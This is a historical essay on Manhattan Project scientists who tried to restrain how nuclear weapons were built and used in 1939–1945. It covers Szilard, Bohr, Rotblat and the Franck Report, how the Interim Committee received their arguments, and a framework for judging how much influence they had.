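# Scientists inside nuclear weapons programs who tried to restrain them, and how much influence they had

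## Who the insiders were and what counts as influence

From 1944 onward, some of the scientists who designed nuclear weapons, or advised the governments that owned them, tried to limit what those governments did with them. Their best-known attempts include a report and a petition from Chicago in the summer of 1945, the 1949 advice against the hydrogen bomb, the long effort to ban nuclear tests, and the argument over missile defence in the late 1960s. An insider here is a scientist who had access to a weapons program's secrets because the program employed or formally consulted them. Insiders could sometimes reach the officials in charge. In return for their access, they accepted rules about what they could learn and whom they could tell.

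### The bomb and the project that built it

A fission bomb gets its energy from splitting the cores, or nuclei, of heavy atoms. When a neutron strikes a nucleus of uranium-235 or plutonium-239, the nucleus can break apart, releasing energy and more neutrons, and those neutrons can split further nuclei. In a small lump of material too many neutrons escape through the surface and this chain reaction dies out. The smallest amount that will keep it going is the critical mass, as the Union of Concerned Scientists explains in *How Do Nuclear Weapons Work?*

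The bomb's builders therefore had to keep the material below that threshold until the moment of detonation and then push it over very fast, which was the hard part. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the US government's own account, published in August 1945, explained that stray neutrons are always present and can start the reaction before the pieces have fully come together. The bomb then blows itself apart while most of its material is still unused. The Hiroshima bomb dealt with this by firing one piece of uranium into another, as in a gun, while the Nagasaki bomb used explosives to squeeze a core of plutonium. The hydrogen bomb, which draws much of its energy from fusing light nuclei, came after the war.

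The Manhattan Project, the American program that built the first bombs with British and Canadian help, employed nearly 130,000 people at its peak and cost almost $2 billion. More than 80 percent of the money went into plants for producing uranium-235 and plutonium. Most of the project was construction and industrial chemistry, although physicists dominate the popular story. According to Goldberg (1995), in *Groves and the Scientists*, General Leslie Groves, an Army engineer who took charge in 1942, regarded the scientists' work as crucial but one component among many.

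Four sites matter here. The Metallurgical Laboratory at the University of Chicago, or Met Lab, was the first facility the government set up specifically to develop the bomb, according to the Department of Energy's *Met Lab*. The physicist Arthur Compton brought together scattered research on chain reactions there in early 1942, and its staff of about 2,000 worked on plutonium and the reactors that make it. Los Alamos, on an isolated mesa in New Mexico, designed the weapons under J. Robert Oppenheimer. Oak Ridge in Tennessee enriched uranium and housed the project's headquarters from August 1943. Hanford in Washington State produced plutonium on an industrial scale.

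A much smaller circle made policy. President Roosevelt's Top Policy Group consisted of Vice President Henry Wallace, Secretary of War Henry Stimson, Army Chief of Staff George Marshall, and two scientists turned administrators, Vannevar Bush and James Conant. Bush ran the Office of Scientific Research and Development, the civilian agency that had managed the uranium work before the Army took over. Groves recalled in Voices of the Manhattan Project's *General Leslie Groves's Interview, Part 4* that, as far as he knew, the project's only communication with the president was through Bush's occasional talks with Roosevelt and his aide Harry Hopkins. He probably overstated this, since project leaders also consulted Roosevelt in 1944 about what to tell Congress. Still, very few people could pass a laboratory scientist's message to the president. In May 1945 Stimson added the Interim Committee,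 which advised on the bomb and postwar atomic policy and had a Scientific Panel of four project scientists.

### Clearances and compartmentalization

A security clearance is official permission to see classified information. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Security and Secrecy* (2014) describes FBI background checks that often took several weeks, and badges that showed how much each wearer was allowed to know. At Los Alamos, scientists with white badges could attend Oppenheimer's lectures on the state of the work. People with red or blue badges were generally told only what they needed for their own tasks.

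Officials had considerable discretion over who got a security clearance. In early 1942 the Navy refused to clear Compton because he had signed petitions that it considered too radical. Bush overrode the refusal. In a letter that the historian Wellerstein presents in *Documents from Restricted Data*, Bush argued that a scientist who might be a risk was perhaps better inside the project, under a secrecy oath and observation, than outside it and free to talk. He even imagined a time when the government should bring in "practically every physicist in the country" with knowledge of the subject. In July 1943 Groves ordered that Oppenheimer be cleared, even though his friends and relatives included Communists and former Communists, because he considered Oppenheimer "absolutely essential to the project." A clearance reflected a scientist's usefulness as well as his loyalty, and officials who needed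 him less could judge the same file differently.

Compartmentalization limited what insiders could argue about. Under the project's regulations, quoted in the National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project*, workers could have information only if they needed it to do their jobs, and only as much as their jobs required. The regulations also divided employees into small teams and barred them from discussing one another's work. Groves called the policy "the very heart of security." Nobody could travel between sites without his permission. Most workers did not know what they were making, although the senior scientists did.

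In June 1943 Groves, Compton and Oppenheimer agreed that the Chicago and Los Alamos laboratories would exchange only information that benefited the work at both. The agreement named the individuals who could take part and listed what they could not pass on, including anything about military weapons or the timetable of developments. The most sensitive matters could be discussed only when Oppenheimer or a designated group leader visited Chicago. A chemist at Chicago's Met Lab who worried about how and when the Army would use the bomb therefore had no authorized way to get the relevant facts from Los Alamos, where it was being built.

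The rules on sharing information were looser inside Los Alamos, but this freedom did not extend beyond the site. Oppenheimer insisted on weekly colloquia, and in a June 1943 memo he tried, as Wellerstein puts it, to find a middle ground between the open exchange that scientists wanted and Groves's restrictions.

Many scientists hated the compartmentalization of their work. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian-born physicist at the Met Lab, told Congress after the war that it had delayed the bomb by eighteen months, because the people who held the two halves of an important insight never compared notes. Nobody can check that estimate, and Szilard gave it while arguing against the controls. The physicist Edward Condon left Los Alamos after a month, complaining that the policy amounted to working with "three hands tied behind your back." Groves, however, believed that narrow assignments made people more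 efficient. James Franck, a senior Met Lab scientist who also disliked the system, conceded in September 1945 that the Army had been right to be strict, though he thought the restrictions had wasted a great deal of talent and time.

Much of this dispute concerned speed, but for a scientist with doubts about policy, the exclusion of elected politicians mattered at least as much. Groves applied compartmentalization to Congress too, and rank alone entitled nobody to know. According to the National Counterintelligence Center, Stimson, Bush and Army representatives briefed three House leaders in February 1944 and four senators in June, because the project needed at least $600 million for the coming fiscal year. Nearly everyone else in Congress remained unaware of the project, including legislators who might have taken up a scientist's objections. According to Wellerstein, they were kept uninformed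 because Congress could have cut the project's funds or forced a public debate, whereas German knowledge of the project probably could not have stopped it.

Insiders often knew more than the secrecy rules allowed. Security officers opened more than 1,500 investigations into unauthorized disclosures, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”* (2014), and Szilard remarked that important matters got through sooner or later. But it was awkward for insiders to use this knowledge in an argument with an official, because they would have to admit they had it.

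The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 moved the weapons program from the Army to a civilian body, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), but kept the wartime restrictions on information, as the Federation of American Scientists' *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act* recounts. Later advisers worked under similar rules.

### Four decisions that are easy to confuse

A scientist who "opposed the bomb" may have opposed the decision to develop, test, deploy or use it. Development means committing money and people to finding out whether a weapon can work and then to building it. Testing means exploding a device to see how the design performs. Deployment means giving finished weapons to military units and putting them where those units could fire or drop them. Use means exploding one against an enemy. The Army's official history (Office of the Chief of Military History, 1985) likewise treats the decision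 to develop the bomb, the test, the preparations for a bombing mission and the decision to use the bomb under separate headings.

In 1945 these steps came so close together that they can look like one. The first test took place on July 16 and the Hiroshima attack three weeks later. After Nagasaki, governments developed, tested and deployed nuclear weapons in large numbers without using another in war, so most of the later disputes concern testing or deployment. A scientist could, without contradicting himself, want the United States to build a bomb before Germany did and still oppose dropping it on Japan, or accept a stockpile and want the tests to stop.

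The distinction between developing and using a weapon also affects how much leverage scientists have. Before a weapon exists, the government depends on the people who might invent it, and officials cannot easily get their opinion on whether it will work from anyone else. Smyth records that Bush made two major decisions about the early bomb program after conferring with scientists and administrators. Once the weapon exists, an aircrew can deliver it without the designers' help, and the remaining questions are about war and diplomacy, where a physicist's training gives him no special authority. This suggests that scientists have more influence over development than over use, though the idea needs to be checked against individual cases.

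### Four levels of influence

Claims about influence go wrong in a similar way, because the word covers several achievements of very different size. It helps to separate four levels:

1. Reach: the advice gets to the person who makes the decision.
2. Agenda: the advice changes what the decision-makers discuss, for instance by putting an option on the table that nobody had raised.
3. Content: the advice changes what they decide, such as a condition, a date or the wording of an order.
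4. Outcome: events turn out differently from how they would have turned out anyway.

The scientists' counterfactual influence is the difference between what happened and what would have happened had they stayed silent. Only the outcome level measures it. Historians may find documentary evidence for the other three levels. A cover letter or diary entry can establish that a memo arrived, minutes show whether a meeting took up its argument, and successive drafts of an order show whether a paragraph came from it. No such document exists for the outcome, because the alternative history never took place.

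Suppose a president has privately decided to cancel a new warhead because it costs too much. A week later his science adviser, who doesn't know this, sends him a memo arguing that he should cancel it because it will set off an arms race. The president likes the argument, cancels the warhead, repeats the adviser's reasons in his speech and adopts the memo's suggestion that the government review the matter in two years. The adviser influenced the content of the decision, since the review was his idea, but the president had decided to cancel before the memo was written. The archives will contain a memo followed by a decision that matches it, with some of the same phrases, and a historian without a record of the president's earlier thinking would probably credit the adviser with the cancellation.

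The opposite mistake is to underestimate influence. A president may reject a memo that nevertheless persuades a young official, who acts on it ten years later when he runs the department. The memo would look like a failure if judged only by the president's decision. For both reasons, the most useful evidence about outcomes tends to be about other people: what the decision-maker already believed, who else was pressing for the same thing, and what rival officials were ready to do.

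### The channels open to an insider

An insider who wanted to change a decision had four main ways to go about it, and secrecy affected every one.

Insiders could seek influence most directly through official advice, by writing a memo to a superior or speaking as a member of a government advisory committee. Such advice could draw on secret facts and had a fair chance of being read. But officials chose the advisers and usually framed the question, so a committee asked how to use a weapon had to go beyond its instructions to say whether to use it at all.

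A petition let people without a seat on a committee show that many of their colleagues agreed with them. In a compartmentalized program, however, the organizers could approach only those who already knew the secret. Any petition that mentioned the weapon was also classified, and it had to go up through the officials whose plans the signers questioned.

A scientist who refused to work or resigned deprived the program of his labor, which mattered more if he was hard to replace. Los Alamos went on without Condon. The scientist also lost his access. Under a long-standing rule that still applies, access requires a present need to know as well as a clearance, and the U.S. Marine Corps warns staff to be careful even with friends who used to work on the same program. Someone who resigned kept his general knowledge, but it began to go out of date once he left.

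Going public meant taking the case to the press, voters or Congress. This was almost impossible during the war. Everyone on the project had signed a pledge of silence, censors at Los Alamos read the mail, and in June 1943 the Office of Censorship asked editors and broadcasters to carry nothing about atomic energy, fission or uranium. That changed in August 1945, when the government announced the bomb and published Smyth's account of how it had been made. Scientists could then speak openly about nuclear weapons, but only using information that was no longer secret. This limit put them at a disadvantage when they argued with the government. The Federation of American Scientists' *Security Classification of Information* observes that officials find it too easy to claim special inside knowledge. A scientist who knew such a claim was wrong might not be free to explain why.

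## From urging the bomb to first doubts, 1939 to May 1945

Before any scientist tried to restrain the bomb, a few had to persuade the US government to take it seriously. Leo Szilard conceived of a nuclear chain reaction in London in 1933, when nobody knew of an element that could sustain one, and applied for a patent the following spring. He had read a novel by H. G. Wells in which atomic bombs destroy the world's major cities, and he did not want the patent to become public. He assigned it to the British Admiralty because, as he explained in his *Reminiscences* (1968), that was the only way to keep it secret. Hardly any other physicist was interested until Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann split uranium in Berlin at the end of 1938. Physicists in several countries could then see how a bomb might work, and Szilard, who had moved to the United States, feared that Germany would build one first.

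### The Einstein–Szilard letter and what it caused

In the summer of 1939 Szilard enlisted Albert Einstein to write to President Roosevelt. Szilard drafted the letter, dated August 2, though the biographer Walter Isaacson, quoted in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Virtual Tour*, holds that Einstein was deeply involved in writing and revising it. They warned that uranium research might lead to powerful bombs. They pointed out that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had seized, and that the son of a senior German official worked at the Berlin institute where physicists were repeating American experiments. They made the modest request that the administration speed up the research and, according to the transcript in National History Day's *Einstiens Letter*, suggested private donors and industrial laboratories as possible sources of help.

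Alexander Sachs, an economist who advised Roosevelt, delivered the letter on October 11, after the outbreak of war had delayed him. Roosevelt told an aide that the letter required action and set up an Advisory Committee on Uranium. By November, according to the Library of Congress (2020), the committee had recommended buying uranium oxide and paying for more experiments. The government provided $6,000. The Carnegie Endowment (2005) dates the start of the full industrial effort to the day before Pearl Harbor, more than two years after Sachs's visit.

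Much of what happened in between owed little to Einstein. Wellerstein (2014) explains in *A bomb without Einstein?* that by early 1941 the Uranium Committee had judged a bomb possible in theory but unlikely any time soon. He thinks that if the matter had rested there, the United States would probably not have had one by the summer of 1945. The push came from Britain, where a similar body, the MAUD Committee, had concluded that a bomb would be much easier to make than the Americans thought. Some of its evidence came from experiments in Liverpool by the physicist James Chadwick and a young Polish colleague, Joseph Rotblat. The British sent another physicist, Mark Oliphant, to make sure the Americans understood the committee's conclusion.

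Bush, who had been running the American bomb work with Conant since mid-1940, accepted the British case late in 1941 (Blank, 2023, *Before there was Oppenheimer there was Vannevar Bush*). He, Ernest Lawrence and Arthur Compton took the uranium work away from the committee and accelerated it. By late 1942 it had become a program to build bombs.

The Nuclear Museum still considers Einstein's letter vital because Roosevelt acted on it quickly. That is a fair account of the first step, but Wellerstein has the better case on the outcome, since Roosevelt had already heard about fission from others and the committee he created had failed to persuade anyone that a bomb was worth trying to build. The government helped exaggerate Einstein's role by slipping his letter into early copies of the Smyth Report. Critics would find it harder to object to the bomb if a famous pacifist had thought it necessary.

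The British scientists therefore deserve most of the credit for the decision, along with Bush, who had the standing to act on what they told him. Scientists as a group still had enormous influence on it, because a technical finding changed the government's course.

### Bohr asks Churchill and Roosevelt to tell Stalin

Niels Bohr, the Danish physicist, escaped from occupied Denmark and joined the Allied project as an adviser. By 1944 he was thinking mostly about the postwar world. He expected a nuclear arms race between East and West, and thought the best chance of preventing it was to tell Stalin about the bomb before anyone used it and to propose international control. The basic physics was no secret, so the Soviets would eventually build a bomb too. Approaching them while they were still allies might create some trust, whereas they would have reason to feel threatened if they first learned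 of the bomb from an explosion.

Bohr had no seat on a policy committee, so he relied on private meetings. He met Churchill in London, and Supreme Court justice Felix Frankfurter later got him an interview with Roosevelt. *Physicists and the 1945 Decision to Drop the Bomb* (Byers, 2002) reports that Churchill angrily rejected the idea, while Roosevelt listened sympathetically.

Roosevelt and Churchill settled the matter without Bohr in September 1944, at Roosevelt's home in Hyde Park, New York. In an aide-mémoire, a short record of their conversation, they rejected the suggestion of telling the world about "tube alloys", the British code name for the project, with a view to an international agreement. They wrote that a finished bomb "might perhaps, after mature consideration, be used against the Japanese", and they agreed to keep collaborating after Japan's defeat. In the last clause, as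 reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Roosevelt-Churchill ”Tube Alloys” Deal* (1944), they ordered enquiries into Bohr's activities and steps to ensure that he was "responsible for no leakage of information particularly to the Russians."

A few days later Roosevelt called Bush to the White House, together with Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser. Bush (1944) recorded in *Bush's Memo of Conference* that the president was very worried about security. Roosevelt wanted to know whether the project's leaders trusted Bohr, and how Frankfurter had heard of the project. Bush and Cherwell defended Bohr, who had contributed to the physics and supplied useful intelligence about Germany. The Russians had invited Bohr to visit, and he had declined. The next day Groves agreed with Bush that Bohr was unlikely to be indiscreet.

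The people who knew Bohr vouched for his discretion, but nobody in the room argued his case. Bush does not seem to have understood it. He believed that Bohr wanted immediate disclosure, a threat against Germany, and a peace maintained by joint British and American control of the bomb. Bohr wanted nearly the opposite on the last point.

In the same conversation, almost ten months before the first test, Roosevelt asked Bush, his chief scientific adviser, whether the United States should actually use the bomb against the Japanese or only test it at home and threaten them with it. Bush answered that the matter deserved careful discussion but could wait, and Roosevelt agreed. Bush told Conant in a memo that he thought Bohr's supposed plan for a threat had prompted the question (Atomic Archive, *Memorandum to Dr. Conant*, 1944).

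Bohr did not try to bypass the two governments. When Einstein heard that Bohr had failed and suggested that they alert leading scientists they knew in other countries, Bohr replied that they should respect the wartime security rules. The American copy of the aide-mémoire was misplaced. After Roosevelt's death his officials had no authenticated text, and Stimson had to ask the British for a photograph of theirs. It arrived with a covering note, published as *Prime Minister Churchill to the Secretary of War (Stimson)*. Some of the Americans planning atomic policy in the spring of 1945 may not have known exactly what Roosevelt had agreed to.

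### Bush and Conant write to Stimson

Bush left the White House alarmed. Roosevelt had talked of sharing everything with Britain after the war, and with Cherwell present, Bush felt unable to reply that too close a partnership with Britain might damage relations with Russia. He was also unsure of his standing to advise on postwar diplomacy. He wrote to Conant that the two of them advised on technical questions and the wartime handling of the project, and that the president had not asked them about what came after. He decided to urge the president's normal advisers to "insist upon giving their advice even if it is not called for."

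On September 25 Bush told Stimson about his worries. He argued that if Britain and the United States kept the bomb to themselves to control world peace, Russia might make an extraordinary secret effort to catch up, with a clash perhaps twenty years later. He thought complete scientific exchange among all countries would reduce the danger of a secret race, and that international control was at least worth exploring. Stimson seemed to agree with much of this. Atomic Archive's *Memorandum to Dr. Conant* (1944), which Bush wrote that day, describes Stimson as tired and doubtful that he could hold Roosevelt's attention long enough. Stimson still thought they should try, if only to complete the record, and accepted Bush's offer to draft something.

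Bush and Conant sent Stimson two memoranda on September 30, one listing the main points about international handling of the bomb and the other giving more detail on its military potential and the need to exchange information. They cited the prospect of a hydrogen bomb, then only a theoretical idea, as a further reason for control (Galison and Bernstein 1989, *In Any Light*). Like Bohr, they favored approaching the Soviets during the war. Roosevelt and Stimson instead kept the bomb secret, which preserved the option of using it as diplomatic leverage.

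Still, Bush and Conant got further than Bohr had. Bush saw Stimson, the secretary of war, within three days of the White House meeting, and Stimson asked for their views in writing. Galison and Bernstein also say Conant's continuing unease helped prompt Stimson to create the Interim Committee in May 1945. This was influence over the agenda, as defined earlier, but it took seven months to appear, and the officials on the new committee could still reject the advice.

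### Rotblat leaves Los Alamos

Rotblat thought of an atomic bomb in February 1939 and tried to put it out of his mind, but the German invasion of Poland persuaded him to pursue the idea. He explained in the National Security Archive's *Interview with Professor Joseph Rotblat* that he wanted the Allies to have a bomb so that Hitler would not dare to use one. He reached Los Alamos early in 1944 and soon concluded that Germany could hardly match the size of the American effort, but he stayed because he could not rule out a German shortcut.

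Rotblat had other worries by then. In *Rotblat Account*, he recalled a dinner in March 1944 at the home of Chadwick, who headed the British team, where Groves remarked that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. Bohr talked to Rotblat about a coming arms race. Late in 1944 Chadwick told Rotblat of intelligence that the Germans were not working on a bomb, and Rotblat asked him for permission to go home.

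The security officers at Los Alamos answered with a thick file accusing Rotblat of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb. Rotblat showed that the agents had made up conversations, and the intelligence chief conceded that the file was worthless. But the chief insisted that Rotblat tell nobody why he was leaving. Security officials threatened to arrest him if he did, according to an account in The New York Review of Books based partly on e-mails from Rotblat. He and Chadwick agreed to say that he was worried about his wife, who was still in Poland. On the train to New York, he lost a box containing all his research notes and correspondence. He sailed on Christmas Eve 1944, and the United States did not readmit him until 1964.

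Rotblat told this story publicly only in 1985, and he warned readers that he had left out "extraneous personal elements". His biographer Andrew Brown thinks he was partly pushed out. *The “Doubts” of General Groves (1946)* (Wellerstein, 2012) summarizes the argument. Groves was in a dispute with the British over French scientists on the project who wanted to visit their former chief, a known Communist, in Paris. It suited Chadwick to remove the non-British members of his team, and Rotblat had kept his Polish citizenship. *The physicist who fought war and cancer* (Brown, 2025) adds that Chadwick saw "very obvious advantages" in having Rotblat back in Liverpool to revive physics there. Brown considers the departure "no less noble" for these complications.

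Rotblat's reason for resigning could have been sincere even if his superiors were glad to see him go, but their willingness to lose him makes his case poor evidence of how the project would have treated a scientist it badly wanted to keep. His resignation had no visible effect on the wartime program, and he may not have meant it as an attempt at restraint. Los Alamos lost one member of its cyclotron group, and because he left on the condition that he stay silent about his reasons, his colleagues could not follow his example or argue with it.

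### Szilard visits Byrnes

In March 1945 Szilard wrote a memorandum for Roosevelt. He argued that people were thinking mostly about using the bomb in the present war, but that its role in the years afterward would matter more and might leave the United States worse off. He warned that an enemy could destroy American cities without aircraft by smuggling bombs ashore in peacetime, trucking them inland and detonating them later. Einstein wrote to the president again, this time to ask him to see Szilard. Byers reports that the letter was unopened on Roosevelt's desk when he died on April 12.

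Szilard then tried to reach President Truman. According to a Stanford chronology, he went to the White House on May 25, and Truman's appointments secretary sent him to James Byrnes in Spartanburg, South Carolina. Byrnes was Truman's choice for secretary of state and his personal representative on the Interim Committee. Szilard brought the memorandum and two other scientists, Harold Urey and Walter Bartky, and tried to discuss an international agreement to control atomic energy.

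The Nuclear Museum's *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016) recounts that Byrnes flatly refused to share the memorandum with Truman. The best-known details of the conversation come from Szilard's recollection. He remembered that Byrnes worried about Russia's hold on Poland, Romania and Hungary, and expected an American bomb to make the Russians "more manageable." On the way out, Szilard told his companions that the world would be better off if Byrnes had been the Hungarian physicist and he the American secretary of state.

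A better-argued memorandum would probably have failed too. Both men thought the bomb would shape relations with the Soviet Union, but Szilard thought it would start an arms race, while Byrnes thought it would give the United States an advantage. Physics could not settle that disagreement, and Byrnes, a veteran politician, had no reason to defer to Szilard on diplomacy. Szilard also had no official standing, and no ally close to Truman who might have taken up his case after Byrnes turned him down.

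### Why so few objected

A few physicists, including Max Born and Lise Meitner, refused to work on the bomb, as Marnham notes in *Shadow of the Bomb*. Galison and Bernstein find that virtually none of those who did work on it challenged its development before Germany's defeat. Joseph Rotblat was the only scientist to leave wartime Los Alamos for moral reasons, according to the Department of Energy's *Joseph Rotblat*.

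Rotblat wondered for years why the others had stayed. The reason he heard most often was curiosity about whether the calculations were right. Those scientists wanted to wait until after the test to join the debate about using the bomb. Others believed that the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan. Some agreed with Rotblat but feared for their careers. Most, in his view, were not troubled and were content to let someone else decide. Rotblat was not a neutral observer, and he drew partly on conversations from long afterward. But Richard Feynman, who worked at Los Alamos, gave a similar explanation. He later told the BBC that in the rush to finish the work he had forgotten to think about why he joined.

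Some scientists may not have known that the original reason for the project, the threat of a German bomb, had gone. Stan Norris, a biographer of Groves, writes in a comment on Wellerstein's 2012 post that Groves was convinced of this only around the start of December 1944. Groves then tried to limit who heard the news so that the scientists would keep working.

The race with Germany had never mattered as much to the officials in charge, as a reason for building the bomb, as it had to the scientists. Byers cites the minutes of a May 1943 meeting at which the project's Military Policy Committee favored a Japanese fleet as the first target, partly because the Japanese would learn less than the Germans from a bomb that failed to explode. On March 27, 1945, the under secretary of war asked Groves whether anyone was reluctant to use the bomb. Groves had heard of nobody, and said that backing away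 now would make a "complete mess" of everything, including the reputations of those who had authorized the work. The two men agreed that the work would still need to go ahead after Germany's defeat ended the race.

Secrecy also hid the doubters from one another. Bush and Conant concealed their fears from the project's scientists, and Rotblat could not explain himself to his friends. At the Met Lab in Chicago, the young physicist John Simpson did not know that James Franck and Szilard were already discussing the questions that bothered him. The Army had ordered the younger scientists to meet only in twos and threes, but they organized seminars anyway. By then the Met Lab had solved most of its major problems, so its staff had time to think about what came next, while Los Alamos was still racing to finish the bombs.

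## The Franck Report and the panel that rejected it, June 1945

Less than a week after Truman's appointments secretary sent Szilard to South Carolina to see Byrnes, Byrnes was in Washington for the meetings where the Interim Committee decided what to advise about using the bomb. Stimson chaired the committee, which first met on May 9, 1945. The other members were Byrnes, Ralph Bard of the Navy Department, William Clayton of the State Department, Bush, Conant and the physicist Karl Compton (U.S. Army, 1957). George Harrison, an insurance executive on Stimson's staff, chaired meetings when Stimson was away.

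Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi, Ernest Lawrence and Arthur Compton, Karl's brother, made up the Scientific Panel, whose members advised the committee but did not belong to it. They provided technical knowledge. According to the Nuclear Museum, officials also hoped the panel would appease discontented scientists on the project. Arthur Compton directed the Met Lab, where much of the discontent was, but the panel included none of the scientists who had begun to question the bomb's use.

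The committee and the panel met together on May 31. *The Atomic Bomb and the End of World War II* (Burr, 2005) summarizes the notes of the meeting, whose topics included the bomb's likely effect on Japan, whether to inform the Soviet Union, and the problem of "undesirable scientists." Members wanted the greatest psychological effect and agreed that the best target would be an important war plant with many workers, closely surrounded by workers' houses. The historian Barton Bernstein regards this choice as an uneasy endorsement of terror bombing, since women and children lived in the houses.

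Over lunch that day, Lawrence suggested a demonstration, since the Japanese might surrender if they saw what the bomb could do. The others rejected the idea, as *The Interim Committee Report* recounts. They worried that the bomb might fail, that the Japanese might shoot down the plane or move American prisoners into the area, and that the weapon would lose its shock value.

On June 1, after hearing from executives of the companies that had built the project's plants, the committee estimated the American lead over the Soviet Union at three to ten years. It unanimously recommended that the United States use the bomb against Japan as soon as possible, on a military target surrounded by other buildings, and without warning the Japanese what kind of weapon it was. Bard later dissented on the warning. Stimson briefed Truman on June 6, and the two men discussed what the Soviets should concede in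 return for any nuclear partnership, namely settlements in Poland, Romania, Yugoslavia and Manchuria.

### Seven scientists in Chicago

On June 2, Arthur Compton briefed the Met Lab staff on the committee's findings, and *The Franck Report and Its Critics* describes the "flurry of activity" that followed. James Franck, a Nobel laureate who had fled Nazi Germany, chaired a group of seven that looked into the bomb's social and political implications. Its members included Szilard and Glenn Seaborg, the chemist who had worked out how to extract plutonium from irradiated uranium. Eugene Rabinowitch drafted the group's report, dated June 11. He later said that Franck and Szilard were responsible for its emphasis on not using the bomb in Japan.

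It is hard to tell how much Compton had disclosed. The group offered the Interim Committee "some suggestions" about the bomb, as if its use were still undecided, and did not mention the recommendation of June 1.

### The argument of the report

Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945) began *The Franck Report* by disclaiming any authority on national policy, but they felt obliged to speak because they were among the few citizens who knew of a grave danger. They argued that science had often supplied a defense against the weapons it created, but that scientists could not promise one this time, so protection would have to come from politics.

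The Franck Report then considered whether the United States could protect itself without an international agreement. Secrecy would not be enough, because Russian scientists had understood the basic facts of nuclear power in 1940 and could retrace the American work within a few years. The project's own staff would also scatter to universities after the war and continue related research. Buying up the world's uranium would fail too, because the old Czechoslovak mines lay outside Western control and the Soviet Union, which covered a fifth of the earth's land, probably had large deposits of its own.

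The point about ores contradicted Groves's policy. In *The Uncensored Franck Report (1945-1946)*, Wellerstein (2012) explains that Groves was secretly trying to secure the world's thorium, another possible raw material for bombs. Groves relied on control of ores even more than on secrecy to preserve the American monopoly.

The Franck Report argued that even if the United States used its larger industry to build more bombs than its rivals, this would give it little protection against a surprise attack. The report estimated that within ten years a bomb containing 20 kilograms of active material, used at 6 percent efficiency, could equal 20,000 tons of TNT and destroy about three square miles of a city. An attacker with ten tons of such material could hope to destroy 500 square miles or more, enough to cripple the country because so much of its industry and population was concentrated in a few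 cities.

The attacker could also hide the bombs in those cities beforehand, a danger Szilard had described in his March memorandum. A country that feared falling behind in the arms race might be more tempted to strike first. Without an agreement, the only defense the group saw was to break up the big cities and spread people and factories across the continent, and they admitted that the difficulties of doing so were "staggering."

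The Franck Report put international control above anything the bomb could achieve against Japan. It argued that every major power, including Russia, would dread nuclear war, so the real obstacle to an agreement was a lack of trust. If the United States secretly prepared such a weapon and suddenly released it on a city, other governments would hardly believe that it wanted to abolish the weapon. The report pointed out that the country had large stocks of poison gas but did not use them, and that polls suggested Americans would disapprove of gas even if it shortened the war. The group also doubted that the first bombs, which would be fairly small, could break Japan's resistance when conventional raids were already burning its major cities.

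The Franck Report proposed instead to demonstrate the bomb in a desert or on a barren island, before representatives of all the United Nations, as the alliance against the Axis was called. The United States could then offer to renounce the weapon if other nations joined in supervising it. But the report accepted that the United States might later use the bomb against Japan if the United Nations and the American public approved, perhaps after an ultimatum to surrender or at least evacuate a certain area.

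Popular accounts tend to omit this condition. For instance, *Prominent nuclear scientists did not recommend the atomic bombings of Japan* (Kutchesfahani, 2020) presents the report as a recommendation not to use the bomb against the Japanese. That is accurate about an early, unannounced attack, which the government was planning, but it makes the report sound more absolute than it was.

The Franck Report made a separate argument for readers who considered international control hopeless. If an arms race was inevitable, the United States should want it to start as late as possible. American scientists were close to a second stage of production, in which they would convert common isotopes of uranium and thorium into bomb material, and this could yield a substantial stockpile in five or six years. On this view even a harmless demonstration was a mistake, because keeping the bomb hidden until then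 would delay other countries' entry into the race, leave them relying on guesswork, and increase the American lead.

The report recommended revealing the bomb soon, and in the right way, if the prospects for control were good, and keeping it secret if they were poor. The group warned that, under secrecy, Congress might not pay for further work on a weapon it had never seen demonstrated, and that other nations would become suspicious if they learned of the work. The group left the choice to the country's political leaders and asked them to treat it as a matter of "long-range national policy rather than military expediency."

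The Franck Report argues mostly on strategic grounds. It calls the bomb an indiscriminate means of destroying civilian life, but chiefly to predict how foreign governments and American voters would react. It says the argument for delay holds "quite independently of any humanitarian considerations." The group may have thought that wartime officials would listen more readily to an argument about American security.

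The scientists and those officials partly agreed. Burr cites the historian Martin Sherwin's observation that Franck's group and Truman's advisers both assumed an atomic attack on Japan would shock the Russians. The scientists expected the shock to destroy trust, whereas Stimson had written in his diary in May that the bomb would be the "master card" in American diplomacy. Both predictions depended on how Stalin would react, and neither group had much evidence about that.

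### How good was the forecast?

The Franck Report predicted that other nations might need three or four years to overcome the American head start, and eight or ten to draw level if the United States kept working hard. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on August 29, 1949, four years and three weeks after Hiroshima, so the estimate of three or four years was nearly right. It was also more precise than the Interim Committee's range of three to ten years. The estimate of eight or ten years was wrong if it referred to numbers of weapons, since the United States still had many times more warheads than the Soviet Union in 1955.

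The first estimate was accurate partly by luck. Franck's group had reasoned that capable physicists could repeat the American work, but the Soviets also had spies inside the Manhattan Project. One of them, the physicist Klaus Fuchs, gave them a description of the plutonium bomb. His reports weaken the argument for delay, which assumed that rivals would not know whether a bomb could work, because Stalin's government already knew a good deal before the first test. Still, keeping the bomb hidden might have gained some time, since Stalin gave the Soviet program far greater priority within weeks of Hiroshima, as the group would have expected.

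### The report's journey through Washington

Franck took the report to Washington on June 12. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017), one of Stimson's aides falsely told Franck that the secretary was out of town, and Franck left the report with an assistant.

In a cover note to Stimson, Compton urged him to study the report but criticized it for ignoring "the probable net saving of many lives" from using the bomb. He added that if nobody used the bomb in this war, the world would have no adequate warning of what to expect in the next one. The second objection was serious because the Chicago scientists were themselves arguing about how to prevent nuclear war in the long term. Stimson's office thus received the report together with a rebuttal from Compton, who was about to help judge the report as a member of the Scientific Panel.

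It is uncertain whether Stimson ever read the report. The Army's account says he referred the scientists' views to the panel himself, and *Why the United States did not demonstrate the Bomb's power* (von Hippel and Yoshida, 2016) also says he asked for the panel's opinion in response. The museum thinks he may never have seen the document. He almost certainly had some idea of its contents, because Harrison sent him a memo on June 26 that recalled the scientists' objections and summarized their main arguments. By then the Interim Committee had reaffirmed its advice.

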